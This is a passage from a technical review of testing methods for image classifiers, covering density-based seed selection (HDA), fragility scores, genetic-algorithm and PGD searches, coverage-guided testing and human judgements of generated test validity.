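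A flow calculates the density of a picture from the density of its code and a factor for how much the flow stretches the space around the picture. HDA does not use such a factor, but this does not guarantee that it avoids the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the density of the code alone ranked house numbers slightly below CIFAR-10, as it should, and that the stretching factor reversed the order. But they also trained a version of Glow in which this factor is the same for every picture, so that only the code can affect the ranking, and the house numbers still ranked higher. These results for flows may not carry over to HDA's much shorter codes.

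Diffusion models, a newer type that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that steers towards high-density images. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. On CIFAR-10, none of the 512 ordinary samples drawn for comparison at each noise level had a higher density than the steered one.

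Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the density. Pictures with smaller compressed files tended to have higher densities, with a correlation of 97%. Six in seven pictures in that test were blurred copies, which probably strengthened the correlation. Diffusion models generate excellent pictures because ordinary sampling never reaches these densest regions. Good samples, such as those in HDA's Fréchet test, are therefore weak evidence that ranking by density works.

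HDA ranks only pictures from the test set, so foreign house numbers and generated cartoons would never enter its ranking. But the preference for simplicity also appears among real pictures. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's test pictures by density using six kinds of model. Five of them put pictures with smooth backgrounds and little detail first and busy ones last. The exception was DINOv2, which was trained on much larger pictures. For four of the five, the ranking correlated at between 0.58 and 0.90 with a ranking of the pictures from smallest compressed file to largest.

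In the experiment most worrying for testing by operational profile, they trained models on a single, very complex picture. Glow's ranking of the whole test set still had a correlation of at least 0.84 with its ranking after normal training, and the correlation was at least 0.94 for iGPT, which predicts pictures piece by piece. An operational profile is supposed to describe what users send. If a ranking barely changes when all but one of the training pictures are removed, it can contain very little information about what they send.

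Lu and colleagues did not test a kernel density estimate over an autoencoder's codes, so HDA may have this bias only partly or not at all. A tester could easily check by seeing whether the top-ranked seeds compress to unusually small files.

The bias also appears in newer models and in data other than photographs. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it for a more recent type of image generator. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that the segments with the highest likelihood in a collection of brain activity recordings were real recordings that were completely flat. A tester who picked seeds from that collection by density would start with the segments that contain the least brain activity.

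Researchers have proposed many corrections since 2019. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, including ratios of two likelihoods and adjustments for input complexity. Lu and colleagues tried a complexity adjustment on Glow, and the corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with simplicity.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) compares each input with a store of familiar examples and distorts it more strongly the less it resembles them. This restores the expected order, in which familiar inputs receive higher likelihoods than foreign ones. The method works even when the flow receives only noise instead of the input, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the comparison with stored examples.

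A more accurate density model may not help either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) fitted a density to features of ImageNet photographs, then deliberately made the fit worse, and the model became steadily better at detecting foreign pictures. An accurate fit is still desirable for ranking familiar pictures by how often they occur, but that is a different task, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other.

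### When training data differ from use

Even a perfect estimate would describe only the pictures it was fitted to. Huang and colleagues fit theirs to the training set and state that they assume future inputs will follow the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on HDA, had already warned that this assumption is often false, because training sets can be balanced and what users send can change after release.

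In the invented digit reader example, 40% of inputs are zeros and 2% are sevens. A density fitted to a balanced training set would understate the probability of zeros by a factor of four and overstate that of sevens by a factor of five, so HDA would spend too much effort on sevens.

If the tester knows how common each digit is in use, they can reweight the training pictures in the density estimate, multiplying the weight of each zero by 4, of each seven by 0.2 and of each other digit by 0.725. This corrects the proportions between digits, provided that the zeros in the training set look like the zeros that users write. It cannot correct for differences in how people write the same digit, for example if the training set came from students and the payment slips come from pensioners.

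The same remedy works for test results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the accuracy for cats by 4/7 and the accuracy for dogs by 3/7.

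### Where a better profile can come from

The most direct source for these estimates is a log of what users have sent. Neither the autoencoder nor the density estimator needs labels, so a tester could fit both to the logged pictures as they are. The tester could also sort the pictures into categories, such as by digit, pen colour or scan quality, and count the pictures in each. These counts would give probabilities for whole categories and avoid the problems of density.

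However, a new product has no logs, and even a long log may miss rare inputs. If one input in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a log of 5,000 inputs has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. The tester also has to keep collecting inputs, because the way people use the product changes.

Zhao and colleagues' plan allows for simulation, which can fill some of these gaps. A simulator can produce as many snowy roads as the tester wants, but someone still has to decide how often snow should occur.

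Wiesbrock offers a systematic way to make such decisions, using the example of a driverless train that must detect obstacles on the track. Experts first list what the train may encounter, such as kinds of weather, track, signals and people, and the properties each can have. They then state how common each property is on its own and how properties depend on one another. An algorithm uses these statements to calculate a probability for every combination of properties, and the tester can use these probabilities to draw representative test cases.

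For example, suppose experts expect snow on 5% of days, winter makes up 25% of the year, and snow falls only in winter. Then it snows on 20% of winter days, so nobody has to estimate that figure. In a large model, this saves the experts from filling in huge tables of conditional probabilities, and when they revise one frequency, the algorithm recalculates the rest.

A profile built this way assigns probabilities to described situations, such as a person on the track in snow at dusk. It does not rank the many pictures that fit each description, so the tester still needs some measure of realism to choose among them. Its frequencies may also be wrong, but an expert can read and challenge them, and the tester can compare them with records once the trains are running, neither of which is possible with a density in a 32-dimensional latent space.

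## Choosing seed inputs and searching around them

In HDA testing, the tester picks seeds from the test set, preferring pictures that have a high estimated density and that the model seems likely to misclassify after a small change. A program then searches the norm ball around each seed for misclassified pictures that a person could hardly tell from the seed. In published comparisons, better seeds mainly increase the share of seeds that lead to a failure, and the search mainly makes the failures look more natural.

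### Predicting which seeds are fragile

Huang and colleagues predict how fragile a seed is from one of two scores, without altering the seed. A tester could instead measure local robustness around every picture in the test set, but that measurement is itself a search for failures, so a tester with enough computing time to do it would not need to choose seeds. If the model misclassifies one altered picture in 100,000, the tester needs about 100,000 tries to see a single failure, and must repeat the work for every candidate seed.

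The gradient score relies on the prediction loss, J, which compares the model's score for the right label with its highest score for a wrong one:

J(x′) = max (f_i(x′) − f_y(x′)), over all labels i other than y

Here f_i is the model's score for label i, and y is the seed's label. J is negative while y has the highest score and reaches zero when another label's score equals it. Huang and colleagues describe the scores as probabilities, but they report average losses as high as 52. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the experiments must have used the model's raw scores.

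The gradient score is the steepest slope of J at the seed:

S_grad(x) = max |∂J/∂x_p|, over all pixels p

For example, if the model gives a picture of a seven a score of 5 for "seven", 3 for "one" and less for every other digit, J is −2. If the steepest slope of J with respect to any pixel is 4, changing that pixel by 0.1 can raise J by about 0.4, and similar changes to a few more pixels might cause a failure. The tester needs access to the network's internals to calculate slopes directly.

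The output-separation score needs only the model's outputs. It measures how close the seed's scores come to those of any picture with a different label:

S_sep(x) = min ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖, over all pictures x̂ with a different label

The double bars mean the largest difference for any single label. If the nearest picture of a one scores 3.5 for "seven" and 4.5 for "one", both scores differ by 1.5 from those of the invented seven, so the seven's separation score is 1.5. A clearer seven, with scores of 9 and 1, has a separation score of 5.5 from the same picture and should be harder to break. A fragile seed therefore has a high gradient score and a low separation score.

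A picture that the model confidently misclassifies can distort the separation score. If the model gives a picture of a 1 the same scores as a clear 7, every clear 7 lies close to that picture and appears fragile. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models misclassified about 12% of the test pictures, so this distortion could be common unless the tester leaves such pictures out.

To check the scores, Huang and colleagues estimated the local robustness around 1,000 random test pictures from each collection and compared it with both scores. They measured each relationship with the Pearson correlation, whose size ranges from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

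| Collection | Correlation, gradient score | Correlation, separation score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.631 | 0.564 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| SVHN | 0.747 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.603 | 0.668 |
| CelebA | 0.639 | 0.728 |

The separation score did significantly better on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and the gradient score did on MNIST. Huang and colleagues used the separation score in their later comparisons. Based on the squared correlations, the scores account for about 32% to 62% of the variation. That is enough to pick a fragile group from thousands of pictures, but not to be confident about any one picture.

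Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested a similar idea on models trained to resist small changes. For each picture, they compared the gap between the model's two highest scores with the distance to the nearest picture that the model labels differently. They estimated this distance with an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the model's label, and ran it on all 10,000 test pictures in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For most models the two quantities ranked the pictures in a similar order, with correlations of up to 0.86, but for two models they agreed much less.

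This supports predicting fragility from outputs, with two reservations. Distance to the nearest failure differs from the share of the ball that fails, since an otherwise robust picture may have a single failure very close to it. Ngnawé and colleagues also warn that these distances may mean little for ordinary models, since an attack can make them fail on every picture.

A score calculated at one point cannot guarantee how a model behaves at nearby points. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves this for two common measures of confidence, the loss and the gap between class scores. A model can classify a picture with almost no loss and a very large gap, yet be highly unstable close to it. The gradient can also mislead, because the loss may be flat at the seed and rise steeply a short distance away. A tester who relies on such scores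 will miss some fragile pictures.

### Ranking seeds by density and fragility

To combine the two criteria, the tester calculates the density and one fragility score for every picture in the test set and rescales both to the same range. The tester then multiplies the two values and keeps the k pictures with the highest products, where k depends on the budget.

Huang and colleagues modelled this product on the weighted sum for reliability, in which each region contributes its probability multiplied by its failure rate. If both factors were exact, the region with the highest product would cause the most failures in use. But density and the fragility score are proxies for probability and failure rate, so the product ranks regions only roughly.

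Here is how it would rank three invented seeds:

| Seed | Density | Separation score | Fragility (1 minus separation) | Density × fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Slanted seven | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Smudged four | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The slanted seven comes first, although the zero is denser and the four is more fragile. Multiplying by the separation score would put the zero first, because a high separation score means a robust seed. The tester must therefore invert the score, but Huang and colleagues' list of steps doesn't include a rule for this. The choice of rule can change the ranking. If the tester divides 1 by the separation score and rescales the results so that the largest is 1, the products become 0.06, 0.10 and 0.15, and the smudged four moves from last place to first.

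Huang and colleagues compared their seeds with random ones and with seeds from two methods for deciding which pictures to label first. DeepGini selects the pictures for which the model's output is least certain. Distance-based surprise adequacy measures distances between the network's internal features. It selects pictures that are far from the nearest training picture with the same predicted label, relative to how far that training picture is from other classes. The table gives the average density of 100 seeds chosen by each method. Huang and colleagues normalised the densities using the training set.

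| Collection | Random | Surprise adequacy | DeepGini | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0034 | 0.0016 | 0.0018 | 0.0293 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0226 |
| SVHN | 0.0032 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.0132 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0397 |
| CelebA | 0.0034 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0118 |

HDA's seeds have between 3.5 and 12 times the density of random ones. The same density estimate was used to choose the seeds and to evaluate them, so this confirms that the ranking works as intended, but not that users send such pictures more often. The more informative result is that seeds chosen with DeepGini and surprise adequacy have only 15% to 55% of the density of random ones. Huang and colleagues explain that pictures the model is likely to misclassify are usually unlike most of the training data. A tester who looks only for likely mistakes will therefore tend to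 start from unusual pictures.

HDA's seeds were also less robust than random ones on every collection. The DeepGini and surprise seeds were about as robust as random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the largest study of seed choice. In that study, *Seed Selection for Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Zhi, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran more than 14,000 tests with seven configurations of testing tools. Seeds with a small gap between the model's two highest output probabilities usually led to the most failures. Like DeepGini, this measure identifies pictures on which the model is undecided.

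For example, in 5,000 rounds on SVHN, a tool called DeepHunter found 19,590 failures from seeds with small gaps, 4,863 from random seeds and 3,158 from seeds with large gaps. On MNIST, plain random testing found about nine times as many failures from small-gap seeds as from random ones. There were exceptions, such as on CIFAR-10, where another tool, TensorFuzz, did best with the seeds on which the model was most confident.

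One possible reason for the disagreement is that Zhi and colleagues counted the failures that testing tools produced, whereas Huang and colleagues estimated the share of failures in a small ball. The tools may have changed inputs enough to move them outside that ball.

Zhi and colleagues also tried a surprise score based on the density of the network's internal features, choosing pictures where this density was lowest. This is nearly the opposite of HDA, which favours pictures from high-density regions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the low-density seeds usually led to more failures than random ones, but they had no clear advantage on SVHN or CIFAR-10. Favouring high-density pictures may therefore lead to fewer failures on simple datasets and make little difference on harder ones. The comparison is indirect, because HDA measures density in an autoencoder's codes rather than in the features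 of the network under test.

### Problems with a fixed list

HDA takes the k highest products, and no step keeps the seeds apart. Pictures close to one in a dense region are likely to be in a dense region too. If the model is fragile there, the list may contain dozens of nearly identical pictures, such as zeros written in the same way in the invented digit reader. Finding a failure near each would look like many successes, but a single repair might remove them all.

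The tester could limit how many seeds come from each class or require a minimum distance between their codes. Some tools already choose seeds for variety. DeepMetis, for instance, starts with a random picture and repeatedly adds others that differ from those already chosen. In Zhi and colleagues' MNIST tests, DeepHunter found 3,555 failures from DeepMetis seeds, more than the 2,424 from random seeds but far fewer than the 8,455 from small-gap seeds, which are chosen by uncertainty. The count does not show how many of those 8,455 failures belong to the same failure region.

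A fixed list also gives no estimate of the failure probability. Pictures outside the list can't be selected, so the tester learns nothing about them. Those on the list are there because they seem fragile, so they should fail more often than average, by an unknown amount. The weighted sampling that Zhao and colleagues planned would allow an estimate, because the tester knows each picture's chance of selection and can correct for it.

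Testing tools can also neglect seeds after the tester has chosen them. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) measured the share of seed pictures that led to at least one failure. Averaged over four collections, the share was 7% for TensorFuzz, which usually continues with one of the pictures it altered most recently. It was 65% for DeepHunter, which becomes less likely to pick a picture the more it has used it. DeepHunter counts each altered copy separately, however, so the descendants of one seed can still take up much of the effort. When Vekariya and colleagues set a limit of about 100 alterations per original seed, the share rose to 78%.

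Their aim was to give every seed a fair chance, which suits a test set that already resembles use. HDA instead favours dense seeds twice, when it chooses seeds and when it divides the test cases among them. Of 1,000 test cases, the three invented seeds above would receive 545 for the zero, 364 for the seven and 91 for the four. Frankl and colleagues' analysis suggests that such strong weighting makes sense when the tester can run few tests, but wastes effort when the tester can run many.

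### The search around each seed

HDA searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and randomly changes the results. The search needs only the model's outputs. Every candidate is an altered copy of the seed in which no pixel differs from its original value by more than the radius r.

The search has two aims. It tries to raise the prediction loss J above zero, so that the model gives a wrong answer, and to keep the picture as close as possible to the seed. Huang and colleagues tried three standard measures of closeness, written here as L:

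- Mean squared error is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Since a smaller error is better, L uses its negative.
- The peak signal-to-noise ratio is 20 log₁₀(MAX/√MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error and MAX is the largest possible pixel value.
- The structural similarity index compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two pictures.

The radius alone does not ensure good quality, because it limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels do. If all 1,024 pixels of an MNIST picture change by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.01 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. If only 100 pixels change by 0.1, the picture still lies on the edge of the same ball, but the error is about a tenth as large and the ratio rises to 30 decibels.

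The published algorithm has 20 lines:

1. Line 1 defines two fitness functions, F₁ = J and F₂ = J + αL, where α is the weight on image quality.
2. Lines 2 to 4 create a population of N pictures by adding random noise between −r and r to the seed's pixels.
3. Line 5 begins a loop, which ends after T rounds or when the best value of F₂ stops improving.
4. Lines 6 and 7 calculate F₁ and F₂ for every picture in the population.
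5. Lines 8 to 12 select parents. If the model still classifies most of the pictures correctly, those with a high F₁ are more likely to become parents. Otherwise, those with a high F₂ are.
6. Line 13 pairs the parents and produces children by randomly exchanging half of their pixels.
7. Line 14 changes some of the children's pixels at random, without leaving the ball, and puts the parents back into the population.
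8. Lines 15 and 16 add one to the count of rounds and close the loop.
9. Lines 17 to 20 calculate F₂ once more and return the m pictures with the highest values.

A picture's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. Most values of F₁ are negative at the start, so anyone reproducing the algorithm has to shift them above zero first to get sensible probabilities. The final ranking does not check whether J is positive. A picture almost identical to the seed could score well on F₂ even though the model classifies it correctly, so the tester should discard such pictures.

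### Why there are two fitness functions

Using a single fitness function can push failures out of the population. Suppose an unchanged seed has J = −2 and a quality term of 0, the best possible value, while an altered copy that the model misclassifies has J = 0.5 and a quality term of −3. With α = 1, F₂ is −2 for the seed and −2.5 for the altered copy. A search that uses only F₂ would rank the seed higher and move away from the failure.

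The switching rule prevents this. While most of the population is correctly classified, the program uses F₁, which gives the failure 0.5 and the seed −2. Failures therefore become more common. Once they are in the majority, the program switches to F₂ and improves their appearance. Some of the new pictures may be classified correctly again, and if these become the majority, the program returns to F₁.

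Huang and colleagues compared this rule with an ordinary genetic algorithm that uses F₂ throughout. As they increased α, the share of failures in the ordinary algorithm's population dropped sharply to zero. The two-step version's share stayed at about 60%, as expected from a rule that changes direction at the halfway point. Image quality was high only when α was large, where the ordinary algorithm no longer produced failures.

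Adding mean squared error as the quality term to a search that used only J reduced the Fréchet distance between the failures and their seeds from 2.74 to 0.14 on Fashion-MNIST and from 96 to 66 on CIFAR-10. The signal-to-noise ratio gave similar results on all five collections, as expected, because it is calculated from the mean squared error and ranks altered copies of a seed in the same order. Structural similarity did significantly worse than mean squared error.

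Failures that look better have a smaller prediction loss, meaning that the wrong label outscores the correct one by less. Huang and colleagues suggest that failures with a high loss may be more useful for retraining, so setting α very high may lose some of that benefit.

### Comparison with other searches

Huang and colleagues compared HDA's search with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that uses the network's gradients. PGD calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back into the ball if the step took it outside, and repeats. It has no step for preserving image quality.

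Researchers have also tried coverage-guided testing, which comes from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every part of the code. For a neural network, the usual measure is neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test activates above a threshold. A testing tool repeatedly alters seeds and keeps the altered copies that activate new units. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies of this approach. According to the review, the approach assumes that wider coverage makes errors easier to find, but the link between coverage and the goals of testing remains an open problem.

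Huang and colleagues ran each search on random seeds and on seeds chosen by density and fragility. This table gives the share of seeds from which each combination found a failure, averaged over ten models per collection:

| Search | Seeds | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | random | 42% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| PGD | selected | 79% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
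| Coverage-guided | random | 0.02% | 15% | 1.4% | 15% | 8% |
| Coverage-guided | selected | 3% | 49% | 14% | 45% | 29% |
| HDA | random | 21% | 99.9% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| HDA | selected | 68% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

(Huang and colleagues define the measure as a share of seeds but elsewhere call it a share of the generated test cases, which may explain the very low figures for coverage-guided testing.)

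The coverage results support Guo and colleagues' doubts. On MNIST, the random seeds and their altered copies activated 98% of the units but led to almost no failures. However, the tool only added random noise to pictures within the small ball, so this was a weak version of coverage-guided testing. Vekariya and colleagues' tool uses fog, rain, blur and changes of brightness, which can alter a picture far more. It may find more failures, and some may be closer to what a camera would record, but they lie outside the small ball that HDA searches.

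Image quality and running time tell a different story from the share of seeds. These are the figures for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a lower Fréchet distance is better):

| Search | Seeds | Fréchet distance, MNIST | Fréchet distance, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, MNIST | Seconds, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | random | 0.705 | 96.1 | 0.038 | 9.3 |
| PGD | selected | 0.696 | 98.6 | 0.031 | 9.7 |
| Coverage-guided | random | 0.802 | 87.9 | 249 | 6,678 |
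| Coverage-guided | selected | 0.804 | 90.5 | 81 | 1,823 |
| HDA | random | 0.094 | 62.6 | 74 | 352 |
| HDA | selected | 0.042 | 65.8 | 204 | 709 |

HDA's failures look much closer to their originals, but HDA takes far longer to find them. With selected seeds on MNIST, it took 204 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long as PGD's 0.03 seconds. On the three colour collections, it took between 25 and 73 times as long. Much of this difference comes from the settings. HDA used a population of 1,000 for up to 500 rounds, so one seed could require around half a million evaluations of the model, whereas PGD took ten steps.

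This search time weakens the case for choosing seeds in advance when the tester can see inside the network. At the speeds in the table, PGD could search around all 10,000 MNIST test pictures in less time than HDA needs for two selected seeds. The tester could then rank the failures by density, without predicting which seeds were fragile. Seed choice is more valuable when each search is slow, as it is for HDA and for testers who can see only the model's outputs.

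Huang and colleagues describe HDA as faster than coverage-guided testing, and it was in nine of their ten comparisons. The exception was MNIST with selected seeds, where coverage-guided testing was faster, at 81 seconds. Newer coverage measures are also much faster. In Vekariya and colleagues' experiments, a full run of 15,000 rounds took about 128 minutes on average with the fastest measure, which tracks how far altered pictures move from the centre of their class. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and the slowest measure took more than two days. The choice of measure had much less effect on the coverage achieved. HDA's speed advantage over neuron coverage may therefore not extend to the fastest tools now available.

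### Separating the seeds from the search

On MNIST, HDA does better than PGD at finding failures under the default settings (68% against 42%), but only because HDA uses selected seeds and PGD uses random ones. With the same selected seeds, PGD reaches 79%. Using selected seeds instead of random ones raises PGD's result by 36 percentage points and HDA's by 47. Replacing PGD with HDA's search lowers the result by 21 points on random seeds and 11 on selected ones.

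Outside MNIST, it is hard to judge how much seed choice helps these two searches, because both already broke most or all of the random seeds. Only SVHN had room for improvement, and selection raised the share HDA broke there from 84% to 99%. Selection made a larger difference to the coverage-guided search, roughly tripling its success on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA and increasing it about tenfold on SVHN. Seed selection seems most useful when the search is weak or the model is hard to break.

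PGD may have been at a disadvantage on MNIST. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.078, but the radius was 0.1, so PGD could not reach the edge of the ball unless it began from a random point inside it. AutoAttack, a stronger attack that combines several others, broke 79% of the random MNIST seeds, a larger share than HDA broke with selected seeds.

The improvement in image quality comes mainly from HDA's search. On random MNIST seeds, replacing PGD with HDA reduced the Fréchet distance from 0.705 to 0.094, whereas selecting seeds for PGD barely changed it. Selecting seeds reduced PGD's distance from 2.94 to 1.35 on Fashion-MNIST, but slightly increased the distance for both searches on CIFAR-10.

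PGD is a weak baseline for quality because it moves the input as far within the ball as it needs to raise the loss. A more demanding test would compare HDA with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, such as the one Ngnawé and colleagues used to measure distances. Huang and colleagues' results show that a quality term works, but not that a genetic algorithm is the best way to use one.

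### The test on more robust models

Huang and colleagues also tested HDA on models that had gone through adversarial training, in which developers include altered pictures with their correct labels in the training data. They compared it with PGD, AutoAttack and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the whole picture in a single step. The shares of seeds with failures were:

| Collection | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | HDA |
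|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3% | 1% | 5% | 37% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 20% | 27% | 90% |
| SVHN | 32% | 51% | 51% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 46% | 42% | 87% |
| CelebA | 40% | 37% | 41% | 97% |

They concluded that adversarial training affects HDA less than the other three attacks, but the attacks did not use the same seeds. HDA searched around pictures chosen for their fragility, with densities between 0.0103 and 0.0261. The seeds for the other three attacks were not chosen for fragility, and their average density was between 0.0028 and 0.0042, about the level of random pictures.

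Seed choice probably matters more on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones. Adversarial training leaves some pictures robust and others fragile, so a tester gains a lot by knowing which are fragile, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that the outputs of such models usually predict this well. HDA's search is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because on ordinary models PGD did at least as well as HDA on all five collections when both used selected seeds.

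To settle the question, Huang and colleagues would have to run all four searches on both sets of seeds, as they did for PGD and coverage-guided testing on ordinary models. Zhi and colleagues recommend accounting for the choice of seeds in any comparison of testing tools, because changing the seeds alone can multiply the number of failures a tool finds.

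## Generating test inputs from a learned distribution

HDA searches only the small ball around a real picture, so it cannot find a failure on a digit written further to the left or with a longer stem. Other methods allow larger changes and rely on a generative model to keep the results plausible. Some change the pixels and use the generative model to reject pictures that look unlike the training data. Others change a picture's code in the latent space and decode it into a new picture. With either approach, the tester can no longer assume that the new picture keeps its seed's label.

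### Adding a density term and a threshold

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, took the first approach. They used a variational autoencoder whose decoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel. To score a picture, they encoded it, drew a code from the resulting Gaussian, decoded that code, and calculated how probable the original pixels were under the decoder's output. An autoencoder trained on digits rebuilds shoes badly, so a picture of a shoe gets a low score.

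This score is called the reconstruction probability. Unlike the density in HDA, it measures how well a picture survives encoding and decoding.

To choose a threshold, Dola and colleagues needed examples of both valid and invalid pictures. For MNIST, they treated its own test set as valid and the clothes in Fashion-MNIST as invalid. For SVHN, the invalid pictures came from CIFAR-10. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of flagged pictures that deserve the flag) and recall R (the share of deserving pictures that get it):

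F = 2PR / (P + R)

The best thresholds scored 0.99 on MNIST and 0.94 on SVHN, out of a perfect score of 1. Dola and colleagues chose these datasets partly because models trained on them avoid a problem seen with CIFAR-10, where models give unfamiliar images higher densities than familiar ones.

They then scored tests from three earlier tools on eight networks. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of a picture, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic calculates inputs that activate particular neurons. On average, 42% of the tests fell below the threshold, but the share varied widely. All of DeepConcolic's tests fell below it. On MNIST, more than 90% of DeepXplore's tests fell below it when the tool pasted a patch over the digit, but under 1% did when it altered random small squares.

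Invalid tests can also inflate neuron coverage. In one sample of DeepXplore's tests on a network with 52 neurons, the valid tests activated 36 neurons (coverage of 0.692). Adding the invalid tests raised this to 42 (0.808). A tester who selects tests for coverage would therefore keep many pictures that are not plausible digits.

To produce more valid tests, Dola and colleagues added the reconstruction probability p(x) to DeepXplore's objective:

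objective = obj₁ + λp(x)

Here obj₁ rewards neuron coverage and disagreement between several networks trained on the same data, and λ sets the weight of the new term. For each seed, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Encode the picture, draw a code, decode it and calculate p(x).
2. Calculate how the objective changes with each pixel, and keep only changes of the permitted kind, such as brightening.
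3. Move the picture a small step in that direction.
4. Calculate the new picture's reconstruction probability. If the networks disagree about the picture and the probability reaches the threshold, keep the picture and go to the next seed. Otherwise return to the first step, for up to 30 rounds.

The check in the last step needs no label, because if two networks give different answers to a picture with one right answer, at least one is wrong. The check misses mistakes that all the networks share.

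From 200 seeds per dataset, this version found 5.6 times as many valid failures on MNIST as DeepXplore with a filter added afterwards, and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. For the smallest MNIST network, the number of valid failures rose from 1 to 29. The average time to produce a valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes, although most seeds still led to no valid failure.

However, Dola and colleagues used the same autoencoder to guide the search and evaluate the results. When they replaced it with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, some results changed substantially. The autoencoder had accepted more than half of DLFuzz's tests on every MNIST network, but PixelCNN++ rejected them all.

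### Changing the code instead of the pixels

Sinvad, an early latent-space tool, encodes a seed, adds a random number to one element of its code and decodes the result. It repeats this, guided by the classifier's output, until the predicted class changes. A single element of the code can affect the whole picture, so a small change may thicken a digit's strokes, open a closed loop, or tilt the digit or move it to one side. In photographs, it may change an animal's pose or colour.

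The label becomes uncertain because codes vary continuously, with no marked boundary between digits. Some codes between that of a 7 and that of a 1 produce pictures that readers would disagree about. If the classifier switches from "7" to "1" between the two codes, it may have made a mistake, or the picture may really have become a 1. A tool that compares the classifier's answer with the seed's label counts a failure in both cases.

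Searching for inputs that change the classifier's answer makes this problem worse, because the most reliable way to change a good classifier's answer is to change the digit itself. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) cite their earlier finding that generated failures are more likely to be invalid when the classifier is high-quality. The problem will therefore tend to grow as models improve.

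Some recent tools deliberately move seeds towards other classes. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) choose a picture from a different class and move the seed's code part of the way towards that picture's code. They then replace the result with the nearest entries in a fixed list of learned codes, which helps to keep the decoded picture plausible. They use many pictures from other classes to explore many directions around one seed.

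Duan and colleagues treat a changed answer as evidence that the model's decision is unstable, not as a definite error. This is sensible, but the failure probability measures how often the model is wrong, so someone still has to determine which changes are mistakes. They also compare pairs of models, as DeepXplore does, a method that doesn't rely on the seed's label.

### What people recognise

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the output of five tools. They defined an input as valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the model's domain, so a photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, though the classifier will still label it as an animal.

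Each tool produced 100 misclassified pictures from MNIST and 100 from SVHN, starting from pictures of the digit five. Four of the tools also produced 20 pictures each from ImageNet, starting from pictures of pizza. Two of the 220 participants judged each picture, either choosing a label or saying that it did not belong to the domain. Riccio and Tonella discarded a picture when its two judges disagreed about whether it belonged to the domain, which happened for 24% to 32% of the SVHN pictures, depending on the tool.

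People often disagreed with Dola and colleagues' threshold. On MNIST, the two assessors agreed about 99 of DLFuzz's pictures and accepted them all, but the threshold rejected 59 of these. MNIST digits have a black background, so faint noise that people ignore greatly reduces the reconstruction probability. On ImageNet, the threshold accepted every picture, including some from Sinvad that people saw as meaningless patchworks. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs can rebuild almost any texture, even when the whole picture makes no sense.

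The larger problem was that many recognisable pictures no longer showed a five. In this table, the share that kept its label is a share of the valid pictures:

| Tool | What it changes | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | latent code | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
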